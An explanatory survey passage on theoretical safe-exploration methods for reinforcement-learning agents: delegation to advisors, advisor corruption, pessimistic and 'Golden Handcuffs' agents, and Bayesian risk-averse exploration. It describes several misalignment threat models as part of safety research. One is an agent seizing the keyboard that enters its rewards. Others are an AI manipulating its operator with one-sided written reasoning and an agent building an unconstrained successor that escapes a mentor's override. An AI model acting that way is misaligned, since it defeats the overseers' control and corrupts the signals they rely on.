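A calibrated advisor would make this mistake once in a thousand such cases, while an overconfident one might make it fifty times. The agent's behaviour would still be near-optimal under Corollary 1 in all fifty cases where it died, because the corollary defines near-optimality only relative to the advisor's beliefs. The agent would get its first evidence of the overconfidence by entering the trap, when it is too late to change course.

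The advisor may also believe in a trap that does not exist. In the earlier choice between a routine that gives a reward of 0.9 per round and an untried but harmless action that gives 1, an advisor who puts the risk of death at 0.2 keeps to the routine, and so does the agent. Their regret is 0.1 at every planning scale. Delegation can correct Bayesian paranoia that comes from the agent's own prior, but not paranoia that the agent adopts from the advisor.

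### When the advice goes bad

An advisor may also start out reliable and later become unreliable. Kosoy's examples are sabotage of the channel that carries the advice, manipulation of the human operator, and replacement of the operator. She calls this corruption and treats it as permanent. The main theorem holds however the advisor behaves after corruption, provided that corruption is avoidable and that, until it happens, the advisor acts as if the agent would do as badly as possible forever after corruption.

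An event is avoidable if there is a family of policies whose regret and whose probability of causing the event within the first D(t) rounds both go to zero, where D(t) grows faster than t. Kosoy uses this in her proof by imagining a second environment in which corruption brings the worst achievable utility. No policy does better in the imaginary environment than in the real one. The best achievable value is nearly the same in both, because the agent can avoid corruption with almost no loss of utility. An agent with low regret in the imaginary environment therefore also has low regret in the real one.

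D(t) must grow faster than t because the rounds after D(t) account for a fraction e^(-D(t)/t) of the total value. If D(t) were equal to t, corruption could still spoil about 37 per cent of the value. With D(t) = t ln t and t = 10^6, it could spoil only a millionth.

A commenter objected that the condition is trivial for events that cause no lasting loss. His example was getting hit in the face with a brick before round 3. The agent could dodge, but a family of policies that always gets hit in round 2 would still count as avoiding the brick if D(t) were 1, because one blow reduces the value by a negligible share. The objection would hold if D(t) could grow more slowly than t, as he assumed. But under the definition quoted above, the policies have to avoid the brick for longer than the period the agent cares about, so an event that no policy can prevent isn't avoidable, even if it is harmless.

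Part of the objection still holds, because the theorem guarantees value but doesn't separately guarantee that the advisor stays uncorrupted. The proof only shows that corruption is rare when it could be followed by something much worse than what the agent would otherwise have got.

### A more flexible definition

Kosoy thought her first treatment demanded too much aversion to corruption. By the time the advisor fails, the agent may have learned enough to notice and carry on alone. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaces it with a definition based on how the advisor behaves. If the advisor takes action a with probability p(a), and its most likely action with probability p_max, the apparent loss from a is

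L(a) = (1/β) ln(p_max / p(a)).

The advisor's favourite action has an apparent loss of zero, and an action it never takes has an infinite one. The new definition requires that, for every policy, the apparent losses over a whole run, discounted and averaged, add up to at least the true losses, apart from an error that vanishes as t grows. The original definition required this of every action separately. The advisor can now understate one danger if it has overstated an earlier one on the same path.

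In particular, the advisor's behaviour in corrupt states can be arbitrary if every path to them includes an action it would never take. That action already contributes an infinite apparent loss, so later events cannot make the total too low.

The guarantee no longer needs a separate condition that corruption be avoidable. If a policy always takes the advisor's favourite action, its apparent losses are all zero, so its true losses must go to zero as well. Its regret is the sum of these true losses, so the policy is nearly optimal, and it never takes the action that leads to corruption.

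The definition also covers partial corruption, in which the advisor's behaviour understates each loss by at most δ. About t rounds matter, so the understatements can add up to δt, and the apparent losses on the way into corruption must exceed the true ones by about that much. The necessary excess therefore grows in proportion to t for a fixed δ, and is 1 when t = 10^6 and δ = 10^(-6). A δ of 10^(-6) is enough to stop the advisor from preferring the good button to the worthless one, though it would still avoid the fatal one. With β at 63,000, the advisor would have to avoid the corrupting action about as strictly as the fatal button.

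The agent's policy changes little. It uses apparent losses instead of true ones to decide when to ask, and the regret bound gains one term that goes to zero. But the advisor must still recognise what would corrupt it. If someone can win over an operator through a series of ordinary conversations that the operator wouldn't refuse, no single conversation has a large apparent loss.

If the agent observes its rewards, these can also be incorrect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent that prefers a state because a sensory error makes it observe the maximum reward there, although the true reward is small. Traditional reinforcement learning methods do poorly in such environments, even under strong simplifying assumptions. As one possible solution, the paper investigates richer sources of data, including inverse reinforcement learning.

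According to *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's DRL paper, delegation can protect the reward and advice channels under certain assumptions, and it also prevents harmful self-modification. The designer replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with an inescapable state that gives zero reward, a change to the algorithm that Kosoy has described as trivial. The agent then avoids corrupt states like any other trap. Each hypothesis therefore has to specify which states are corrupt, though the agent needn't know at the start which hypothesis is true.

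### Small mistakes that add up

The results for sane advisors apply to environments with finitely many states. In November 2017, Kosoy gave a counterexample to show that they can't hold for arbitrary environments without a better advisor.

The agent has three actions, a, b and c, where c means "commit". It gets no rewards until it commits. If it commits in round s, it can get rewards only from round s to round 2s. In one environment, the chance of a reward in each of those rounds is the share of earlier actions that were a. In the other, it is the share that were b.

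With a planning scale of t, the best plan is to take the right action for about 0.69t rounds and then commit, which has value 1/4. One wrong action before committing lowers the chance of a reward by 1/s in each of s rounds, so the expected loss is one round's reward. A merely sane advisor can make such mistakes freely. For example, it can flip a coin between a and b in every round until it is time to commit.

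The agent learns nothing about which action is right from this advisor, whose coin flips look the same in both environments, or from the environment, which gives no reward yet. Most of the damage is done before anything could distinguish the two environments. If the agent has taken only a and then commits, it gets 1/4 in one environment and nothing in the other. If it has taken each action half the time, it gets 1/8 in both. Its regret can't go to zero in both environments, so the class isn't learnable, even though it has only two members and no single action before c does serious harm.

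This can't happen with finitely many states, because the environment has to count the agent's actions, and the count grows with t. A β-rational advisor would also avoid the problem, because it would have to favour the right action slightly, and the agent could detect that preference over about t^(2/3) questions. Kosoy considered a stricter kind of sanity that rules out small losses in the distant future, but thought it might be too much to require of the advisor.

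### Dangers the advisor can't prevent

A sane advisor never takes an action that reduces long-run value. Suppose a disaster has some chance of striking each round until somebody prevents it. Every round of delay then reduces long-run value, so a sane advisor must already be taking the best possible countermeasures. Assuming a sane advisor therefore excludes the cases where an operator would most want an agent's help.

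*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* weakens the requirement by dividing states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In safe states, where the threat is over, the advisor must be fully sane. In dangerous states, it may lose long-run value at a small rate δ per round, but it must still take the right countermeasure with probability above ε. It also must not make prevention impossible, except at the rate δ.

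The post illustrates this with a hidden code of n binary digits. In each round, the agent or the advisor adds a digit or deletes the last one, and the catastrophe occurs with probability δ. Pressing a digit key after entering the full correct code ends the danger, but pressing one after a full wrong code causes the catastrophe. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random. It recognises the correct code and then presses a digit key with probability ε. If the full code is wrong, it nearly always deletes a digit.

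The post sets δ in proportion to n^(-5). If n is 30 and δ is exactly 30^(-5), the catastrophe happens about once in 24 million rounds. The advisor on its own needs roughly a billion rounds to find the code by chance, so the catastrophe almost certainly happens first. Someone who knew the code could enter it with about a one in 800,000 risk of catastrophe.

Suppose the agent has ten candidate codes and ε is 0.1. It can enter each in turn and ask the advisor what to do next, repeating the list if the advisor deletes a digit every time. This takes fewer than 6,000 rounds on average, with a risk of about one in 4,000. The advisor only has to recognise the answer, because the agent does the searching. Kosoy compares this to Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the actions that a human overseer would approve of. The string of digits corresponds to a plan that the advisor can accept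 or reject.

The general guarantee is weaker than this. If m is the expected number of rounds that the best policy needs to end the danger, the regret is at most of order

δ × m^(1/4) × t^(3/4).

For t = 10^8 and m = 30, ignoring the constant, this bound is below 1 only if δ is below about 4 × 10^(-7). If δ is well above 10^(-8), the advisor is likely to meet the catastrophe within the planning scale. The theorem therefore helps in a fairly narrow range, where the catastrophe is likely over the whole period but rare in any one stretch of a few million rounds. In the code example, the bound shrinks like n^(-1/4), which is still 0.43 at n = 30.

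The designer must also be right that the advisor is competent once the danger has passed. Kosoy finds this assumption reasonable because it requires only that the agent can bring about a state of the world that the advisor would endorse, that preserves most of the value, and that leaves no further catastrophe that only the agent could prevent.

### When the prior is wrong about the advisor

The DRL agent's safety test allows an action if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. The test is reliable only if the advisor is sane under all of those hypotheses.

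Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 per round and action b gives 1. The agent has two hypotheses. In the first, b is harmless and the advisor takes it 5 per cent of the time. In the second, b is fatal and the advisor never takes it. In reality, b is fatal with probability 0.01 each time it is taken, and the advisor recklessly takes it 5 per cent of the time.

At first the two hypotheses differ about b, so an agent that wants to take it has to ask the advisor. Eventually the advisor takes b. If it survives, which has probability 0.99, the second hypothesis is ruled out. The agent then believes that b is harmless, because b carries no risk under any hypothesis in which this advisor is sane. The advisor took b only occasionally, but the agent now takes it in every round, and its chance of surviving 500 rounds is about 0.7 per cent.

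The safety test would still permit b if the designer added the missing true hypothesis to the prior. The advisor sometimes takes b under that hypothesis too, so once the agent drops the second hypothesis, the advisor might take b under every remaining one. If the prior had contained only the first hypothesis and the true one, the agent could have taken b in the first round without asking the advisor. So the prior has to contain the true hypothesis, and the advisor has to be sane under that hypothesis.

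Watching the advisor longer may not correct such a prior. An advisor who keeps choosing b may know that b is good, or may be mistaken about a bad action. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's behavior isn't enough to determine what it wants when its degree of rationality is unknown. A DRL agent also sees its rewards, but it can't safely use them to test its beliefs about fatal actions.

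### If no competent advisor exists

One reader asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes the best one. To judge an advanced AI's actions, the advisor would have to understand much of the AI's model of the world.

Kosoy's 2017 post gives a partial answer. A designer can reasonably expect an AI to do as well as the designer's own knowledge allows, and Corollary 1 guarantees this if the advisor acts on that knowledge. If nobody knows whether a or b is fatal, an agent that dies half the time does no worse than its designer would. This seems like the right standard for the agent, but it doesn't make the agent safe to run. Corollary 1 also requires the advisor to act on its beliefs with the extreme reliability set by the β condition. Kosoy hasn't proved a similar result for the DRL agent. She expects one to need environments with hidden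 states, because a belief spread over several Markov decision processes is not itself a Markov decision process.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) also compares the agent with the mentor it asks, but it uses the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of the mentor's beliefs. It defines regret as the expected difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's chances of getting through all T rounds. If the mentor's chance is 0.9 and the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is about 0.89. If a reckless mentor's chance is close to zero, an agent with the same chance still has zero regret.

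Neither standard removes the reader's further worry that an advisor who behaves sensibly when left alone may not know what to do in the middle of a plan the AI has started. For example, an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't safely take over when the AI is halfway through building one.

Kosoy agreed that an advisor who takes over without access to the AI's reasoning is a problem, and proposed a diary in which the advisor writes out its reasoning as it works. A sensible advisor wouldn't build a reactor without a written explanation that it understood, so an agent that keeps to what the advisor might do would have to write one too. She had no formal analysis of the idea. She later added that the diary isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could write down every argument the advisor might think of for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it.

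## Treating every unprecedented event as risky

In the delegation theorems, the agent acts alone when a competent advisor might take the same action. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their co-authors have developed agents that instead judge danger by whether something similar has happened before. These agents also have a countable set of hypotheses and an advisor, here called a mentor. But no hypothesis has to describe the mentor as rational, and the environment may depend on the entire history, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

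### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed the first of these agents, Mentee, in response to their theorem that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated. In each round, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose, so it never explores by itself.

The probability that Mentee asks the mentor to take over depends on how much it expects to learn. For every m, it estimates how far m rounds under the mentor would shift its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. It divides each estimate by m, multiplies it by a constant, caps the result at 1 and takes a weighted average. The average also includes stretches that could have begun a few rounds ago, so once the mentor has taken over, the mentor has a fair chance of staying in control long enough for Mentee to learn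 something.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee asks its mentor for help goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The first result relies on a prior with finite entropy, which leaves only a finite amount to learn. A countable hypothesis class doesn't guarantee finite entropy, because a prior over infinitely many hypotheses can have infinite entropy. In the grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked the mentor for help in about 7 per cent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor, averaged over 20 runs.

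Cohen and colleagues claim safety only for Mentee's exploration. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximises expected reward and can enter a trap because of a wrong belief. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to two environments, one where action a is fatal and one where action b is, and the mentor knows which action is fatal. Whatever the constant, the formula limits the probability that Mentee asks the mentor in the first round to about 0.64. If it doesn't ask, it picks a or b itself and dies half the time, so its overall chance of dying is at least 17 per cent.

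### Planning for the worst plausible environment

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the caution to the actions the agent takes on its own. Their pessimistic agent has a parameter β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β that measured an advisor's rationality). In each round it does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the environment, which Cohen and Hutter call world-models, by their current probability. Starting from the top, it collects models until their total probability exceeds β.
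2. It works out the expected discounted reward of each policy under every model in this set. The lowest of these is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or defer to the mentor.

For example, suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. A familiar routine is worth 0.5 under all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 under the first three and nothing under the fourth. An ordinary Bayesian agent tries the new plan, which has an expected value of 0.873. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent does too, because the first three models have a total probability of 0.97, which exceeds β. With β = 0.98, it also has to include the fourth model, so it keeps to the routine.

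To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and computes the value X of acting like that mentor in that world. It then adds positive random noise Z to its best pessimistic value Y and defers if X > Y + Z. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 2 and X exceeds Y by 0.4, the agent defers with probability 0.2. It also defers whenever Y is zero, meaning that every policy leads to zero reward under at least one model in its set.

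In the choice between a and b, that second rule is enough to make the agent defer. With a 50:50 prior and any β of at least 0.5, both environments are in the set, and each action is worth nothing in one of them. If the mentor takes a and the reward is 1, the agent can rule out the environment in which a is fatal and take a by itself from then on. It learns this from the reward and, unlike Kosoy's agents, doesn't treat the mentor's choice as evidence about the environment. With a β below 0.5, the set would contain only one environment, and the agent would gamble.

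Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the agent's current position, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The true environment and the mentor's true policy must be among the agent's hypotheses. Their probabilities then never fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing them. As long as the mentor's policy looks clearly better than the pessimistic one, the agent keeps deferring and learning what happens when the mentor acts. Eventually, all the models in its set predict the results of the mentor's policy almost correctly. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor is then close to its true value, so the agent's chosen policy can't be much worse than copying the mentor.

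The theorem gives no convergence rate and doesn't account for harm already done. An agent caught in a trap still matches its mentor's performance if the mentor couldn't escape either, so safety requires a separate theorem.

### The twin that ends in disaster

In that theorem, an event E is a set of histories, each ending in an action. E happens when the history so far, including the action just taken, belongs to the set. The theorem limits the probability that the agent is ever the first to make E happen. If E does happen, the mentor almost certainly took the action that caused it.

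The proof uses a hypothetical environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Leike and Hutter used the same construction for their dogmatic prior, but gave this environment a weight of nearly 1. Here its weight can be tiny, because the agent's pessimism compensates for the low weight.

Until E happens, the twin and the true environment make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If the twin starts at a tenth of the truth's probability, it stays at a tenth of the truth's probability. If the twin's current probability is greater than 1 - β, the agent's set must contain the twin, because the models outside the set have a total probability below 1 - β. Any policy that would cause E with its next action therefore has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers any other policy with a positive pessimistic value, and defers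 if there is none.

This protection lasts as long as the twin's probability stays above 1 - β. The twin's probability moves in step with the truth's, and by the same result that Hutter used, the truth's probability has at most one chance in c of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is therefore at most

(1 - β) / (prior probability of the twin).

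If the true environment has a prior probability of 1/100 and its twin has a prior probability of 1/1000, a β of 0.99999 keeps the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can take every action for a long initial period. If this raises the probability of the true environment to 1/2 and that of its twin to 1/20, a β of 0.9995 is enough for the same guarantee.

The bound also shows why countability matters for safety. If the prior were spread over an uncountable set in a way that gave the twin probability zero, no β below 1 would give any guarantee.

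### Why more hypotheses make the agent safer

The agent doesn't need a twin to avoid an action that leads immediately to a state with no reward from then on. That action already has a value of zero in the true environment, so it's enough for the agent's hypothesis class to include that environment. The twin matters for events that the true environment rewards but the designers would consider disastrous.

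Cohen and Hutter describe such a case informally. An operator in Oxford watches an agent and enters its rewards at a keyboard. Under one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is. Under another, it is whatever number someone types at that keyboard. The second model is literally correct, and under it the best plan includes seizing the keyboard. If the agent's set contained only this model, the agent would seize the keyboard however large β was. If the set also contained the first model, seizing the keyboard would have a low pessimistic value, because it would hardly satisfy the operator.

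A designer can't list every such model, so Cohen and Hutter ensure that the class contains the twins by making it large. They include every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. Suppose the programs may use time proportional to t³ to produce the first t rounds, and a test for E takes time proportional to t² in round t. A program for the twin runs the program for the true environment and also tests for E in every round. The tests for t rounds take time of order t³ in total, so the twin is in the class too. The designer doesn't have to define E, because an upper limit on how hard it is to recognise is enough, although an event that is harder to recognise generally needs a β closer to 1.

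In an online post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen uses the event that everyone is probably about to be dead as an example. He also discusses actions whose harm comes later. Taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least some given probability is itself an event that happens as soon as the agent acts, so the theorem covers it in principle. But recognising such an action may require predicting its consequences, and that test may be too slow for the model class to include the corresponding twin.

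One corollary is that if a program within the limits can recognise actions that the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the set of top models with a change to the rewards. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as -L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and might lose a great deal.

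The agent maximises ordinary expected value under this prior, with two exceptions. Under the safety override, a mentor takes over for the round if the highest value the agent can expect is -1 or less. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(-1/3) in round t, which lets it learn from its mentors. A random handover lasts ln t / (6(1 - gamma)) rounds, where gamma is the discount factor.

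With gamma = 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 rounds ahead. By round 10^6, it waits about 100 rounds between visits, and each visit lasts about 230 rounds, so a mentor is in charge about 70 per cent of the time. That share falls to about 26 per cent around round 10^9 and 4 per cent around round 10^12.

Unlike the earlier theorems about mentors, the one for this agent gives a rate. In each round, take the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, measured from the agent's current position, and square it. Over T rounds, the expected sum of these squares is at most

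T^(2/3) × [ln T / (4(1 - gamma)) + 4(L + 2)² ln(1/w) / ε² + 6(L + 1)²],

plus terms that grow more slowly. Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and the comparison covers every mentor that the agent picks with probability at least ε. The first term in the brackets comes from the rounds spent on random visits. The second reflects how slowly the agent learns about mentors it rarely sees, and the third covers rewards that arrive after a visit has ended.

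The average goes to zero because the sum grows more slowly than T, but the factors of L² greatly delay this. With L = 1000, gamma = 0.99, w = 2^(-100) and a single mentor, the bound on the average square stays above 1, and so gives no information, until T reaches about 2 × 10^25.

Ebtekar and Cohen bound the safety overrides separately. If true rewards are never negative, the expected number of overrides over the agent's entire life is at most

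L / (1 - gamma) × ln(1/w).

For an expected value to be as low as -1, the agent must give future negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged with the discount weights. Each time it makes such a forecast and no negative reward comes, the models that predicted one lose probability and the true model gains it. The true model starts with probability w and can't rise above 1, so the total probability the agent mistakenly gives to a negative reward in the next round is at most ln(1/w) in expectation. For forecasts s rounds ahead, the limit is s times as large, because the agent makes s of them before it sees the outcome of the first. Averaging these limits with the discount weights gives the factor 1/(1 - gamma).

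With the same values as before, L / (1 - gamma) is 100,000 and ln(2^100) is about 69.3, so the bound is about 6.9 million rounds. At one round per second, that is at most about 80 days of overrides in total, however long the agent runs. The bound depends on the logarithm of the truth's prior probability w, so halving w adds only about 69,000 rounds, whereas it doubled the bound on regret in the general result for Bayes-optimal agents.

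### Why the optimizing policy never causes a simple event first

Ebtekar and Cohen call the agent's own policy, which acts whenever no mentor does, the optimizing policy. They prove that it is never the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that determines, for any history, whether E has just happened. C is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

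The proof assumes a universal prior, in which the agent treats the environment as the output of a computer running an endless program of random bits. We can combine any environment's program with a short program that reads the history and halts the first time E happens, and a fixed wrapper that runs both. The wrapper passes on the environment's observations and rewards until the second program halts, and gives a reward of -L in every round from then on. Every environment in the prior therefore has a twin, though Cohen and Hutter's proof needs only the twin of the true environment.

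Let k be the combined length of the wrapper and the program that detects E. A random program begins with exactly these bits with probability 2^(-k), whichever environment it goes on to describe. Suppose the agent takes an action that causes E for the first time. No earlier observation can have counted against the twins, so the agent must now give endless rewards of -L a probability of at least 2^(-k). No future is worth more than 1, so the expected value after the action is at most

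1 - (L + 1) × 2^(-k).

If L + 1 is at least 2^(k+1), this is -1 or less. The optimizing policy takes the action with the highest expected value, and only if that value is above -1, so it can't take an action that causes E. If no action has an expected value above -1, a mentor takes over.

For example, if k is 20, the twins have a share of at least one in a million, which is enough to stop the agent when L is about 2.1 million.

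An L larger than necessary also protects against repeats of E. The optimizing policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + C). If L is a thousand times larger than necessary, the agent leaves at least the first 36 occurrences to its mentors.

This safety theorem is stronger than the earlier one because it holds with certainty instead of high probability, and the required L doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. Its proof also doesn't assume that the true environment is in the prior. If it isn't, the agent may not match its mentors and the number of overrides may not be finite, but the optimizing policy still won't be the first to cause a simple event.

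### The price of caution

Setting L = 1000, as in the worked example, protects the agent from almost nothing, because it satisfies the condition only if K(E) + C is below 10 bits, and C alone could easily be larger than that. The table shows how L and the bound on overrides grow with the complexity of the event, again for gamma = 0.99 and w = 2^(-100).

| K(E) + C, in bits | Smallest sufficient L | Bound on expected overrides |
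|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.1 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 7.3 billion |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 7.8 × 10^18 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8.8 × 10^33 |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, and a program that recognises a real catastrophe would surely be longer. The theorem gives only upper bounds on the number of overrides, so there could be far fewer. But for complex events, it no longer guarantees that the agent will ever do much by itself.

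Cohen and Hutter's agent has the same problem in another form. They argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 could outperform people, who often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. But the safety theorem requires a much higher β. Suppose the true hypothesis has reached a probability of 1/2, and the twin for some event is a millionth as probable. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, 1 - β must be about 5 × 10^(-9), so the agent could rely only on patterns certain to about one part in 200 million. Cohen writes in his post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman, although he expects a much lower β to be enough in cases like the keyboard.

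Both agents treat harmless unprecedented events the same way as dangerous ones. Reaching round 1,000,000 is a simple event, because a short program can count to a million. With a large enough L, the Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor then, even if nothing else has changed. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if an unprecedented result takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent can't achieve it either. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that the mentors are safe.

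One reader of Cohen's post remarked that extreme circumstances can't prompt this kind of conservative agent to take extreme action. This is true of the agent itself, but the mentor can still respond. If a fire alarm sounds for the first time, anything the agent does next would cause an unprecedented event, "an action taken just after the first alarm", so a sufficiently pessimistic agent defers to the mentor. When the novelty would instead come from the agent's own action and a familiar alternative is available, the agent usually takes the alternative without asking, so the mentor may never hear about the new option.

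Neither agent is practical to build. The universal prior makes the Golden Handcuffs agent uncomputable. Limits on time and memory make the earlier agent computable in principle, but it would still be extremely slow. Cohen suggests an approximation in which an adversary looks for a simple model that fits all past observations but under which the agent's current plan would turn out badly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope to adapt existing machine learning methods, since some recent work suggests neural networks succeed because they approximate the kind of simplicity-weighted prediction that the theory uses. Neither proposal comes with a proof that the safety results would still hold.

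Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then overrides the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Rich hypotheses or rational advisors

Adding hypotheses can be dangerous for Kosoy's agents, because a single hypothesis with an incompetent advisor can invalidate the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem instead depends on not leaving hypotheses out. Their agent can be unsafe if it lacks a model in which some new event is disastrous, while including a false model of this kind only makes it more hesitant. Its models of its mentor can be any countable set that includes the true one, even if some of them describe an incompetent mentor.

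Kosoy's stricter assumption lets the agent learn much more from each answer. In the plant with 1,000 similar rooms, the delegating agent had to ask only once. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, the first turn of a valve in each room is a separate unprecedented event. Describing each event takes at most about 17 bits plus a constant. If L is large enough to protect against events with descriptions of that length, the optimizing policy won't make the first turn in any room, even if the agent has strong evidence that the rooms are alike.

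The standard of performance is also lower. Kosoy's theorems compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment, whereas these agents only have to match a mentor, even one that presses a worthless button forever.

Both approaches require the person the agent asks to actually avoid the disaster, which can be hard. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. They prove that, for any value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so it does better than the mentor. An observer watching the choices therefore becomes 99 per cent sure at some point that the coin isn't fair. Reaching that level of certainty is an unprecedented event, and by the safety theorem a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't cause it. The mentor therefore almost certainly will, with an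 ordinary coin flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99 per cent.

Nothing terrible happens in this example, but a mentor could complete a harmful sequence in the same way. The mentor may have to choose the next action in a dangerous sequence that the mentor would never have started. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event when each inherits the results of other policies' actions.

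## Writing knowledge of danger into the prior, or learning it from similar states

The agents that Cohen, Hutter and Ebtekar designed avoid simple unprecedented events because they can't tell which new events would be disastrous. A designer often knows more. Someone who builds a warehouse robot knows that it mustn't fall down the stairs, even if they don't know how often its wheels slip. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that knows which of the states around it are unsafe but has to learn where its actions lead.

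### Labelled states and unknown movements

The agent can see every state within a few steps of its current one and tell which are unsafe. Its prior covers only the transition probabilities. For each action in each state, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a list of counts, one for each possible next state. The estimated probability of a next state is its count divided by the total. Each time the agent observes a move, it adds 1 to the count for the state that the move led to.

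The possible transition rules are uncountable, so Kosoy's Proposition 1 doesn't apply, but as with the slot machines, close estimates are enough.

The agent uses the counts to estimate R, the risk that an action leads to an unsafe state within the next few steps. An unsafe state has a risk of 1. For an action in a safe state, the agent averages the risks of the possible next states, assuming that it will then take whichever actions look safest. Since an estimate from a few observations may be far off, it adds a margin:

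Φ = R + √(V × C / (1 - C)).

V is the approximate variance of the risk under the agent's beliefs, and C is the confidence it requires. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, the agent can be at least C confident that the risk is below Φ. It considers an action only if Φ is below a fixed limit. If Φ is over the limit for every action, it takes the action with the smallest R. The agent lowers C as it revisits a state.

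Suppose the agent stands beside an unsafe square and wants to step away from it. Its prior has a count of 12 for the intended square and 1 for each of the other four possible next squares, so the estimated risk of slipping into the unsafe square is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. With C at 0.5, Φ is about 12 per cent. Even without the margin, the agent would need 84 such moves without a slip into the unsafe square before R fell to 1 per cent. It would learn nothing from those moves about the same action in another square, because each pair of state and action has its own counts.

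Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge, and each move had a 4 per cent chance of going in a random wrong direction. An episode ended when the agent crossed, entered an unsafe square or ran out of steps. The table gives averages over ten agents with five actions each. The last row shows Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, with a penalty for unsafe squares.

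| Prior count for the intended square (others have 1) | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 96 | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

At a risk limit of 0.01, the agent with a prior count of 12 stayed one square further from danger than the agent with the most accurate prior, a count of 96, because it overestimated the probability of slipping. The count of 96 gives the correct probability, which is 1 per cent in each wrong direction.

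The agent with no information about its movements entered an unsafe square in 28 per cent of episodes under the stricter limit, compared with 11 per cent under the looser one. Near an unsafe square, every action failed the test, so the agent picked one at random. An action that did no harm then looked like the safest, so the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped. The labels were correct throughout, but they were of little use to an agent that didn't know which action led where.

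The agent in this experiment starts again after entering an unsafe square, so these squares aren't traps in the strict sense. The theoretical result also depends on errors being recoverable. The risk estimate converges to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, which it couldn't do if some were fatal.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) also put Dirichlet distributions on unknown transition probabilities, and they evaluate policies by applying a risk measure to the agent's current beliefs. Both take the reward function as known, so the agent again knows in advance how bad each state is and learns only how likely it is to reach that state.

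### A set of safe actions in every hypothesis

Kosoy has sketched a design, which she calls the expanding safety envelope, in which the prior lists safe actions instead of unsafe states. Each hypothesis comes with a set of state-action pairs, which has to meet nearly the same conditions as a sane advisor's choices. If the hypothesis is true, every action in the set must be safe in its paired state, and the set must include an optimal action for every state. The designer specifies this set, and the agent has no advisor to ask.

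The agent starts by choosing at random among actions that are safe under every hypothesis. It eventually settles in a group of states that it keeps revisiting, and there it learns what these actions do. This rules out some hypotheses, so more actions may now be safe under all the remaining ones. The agent adds these to the actions it chooses from and repeats the process until it either knows enough to act optimally or can make no further progress.

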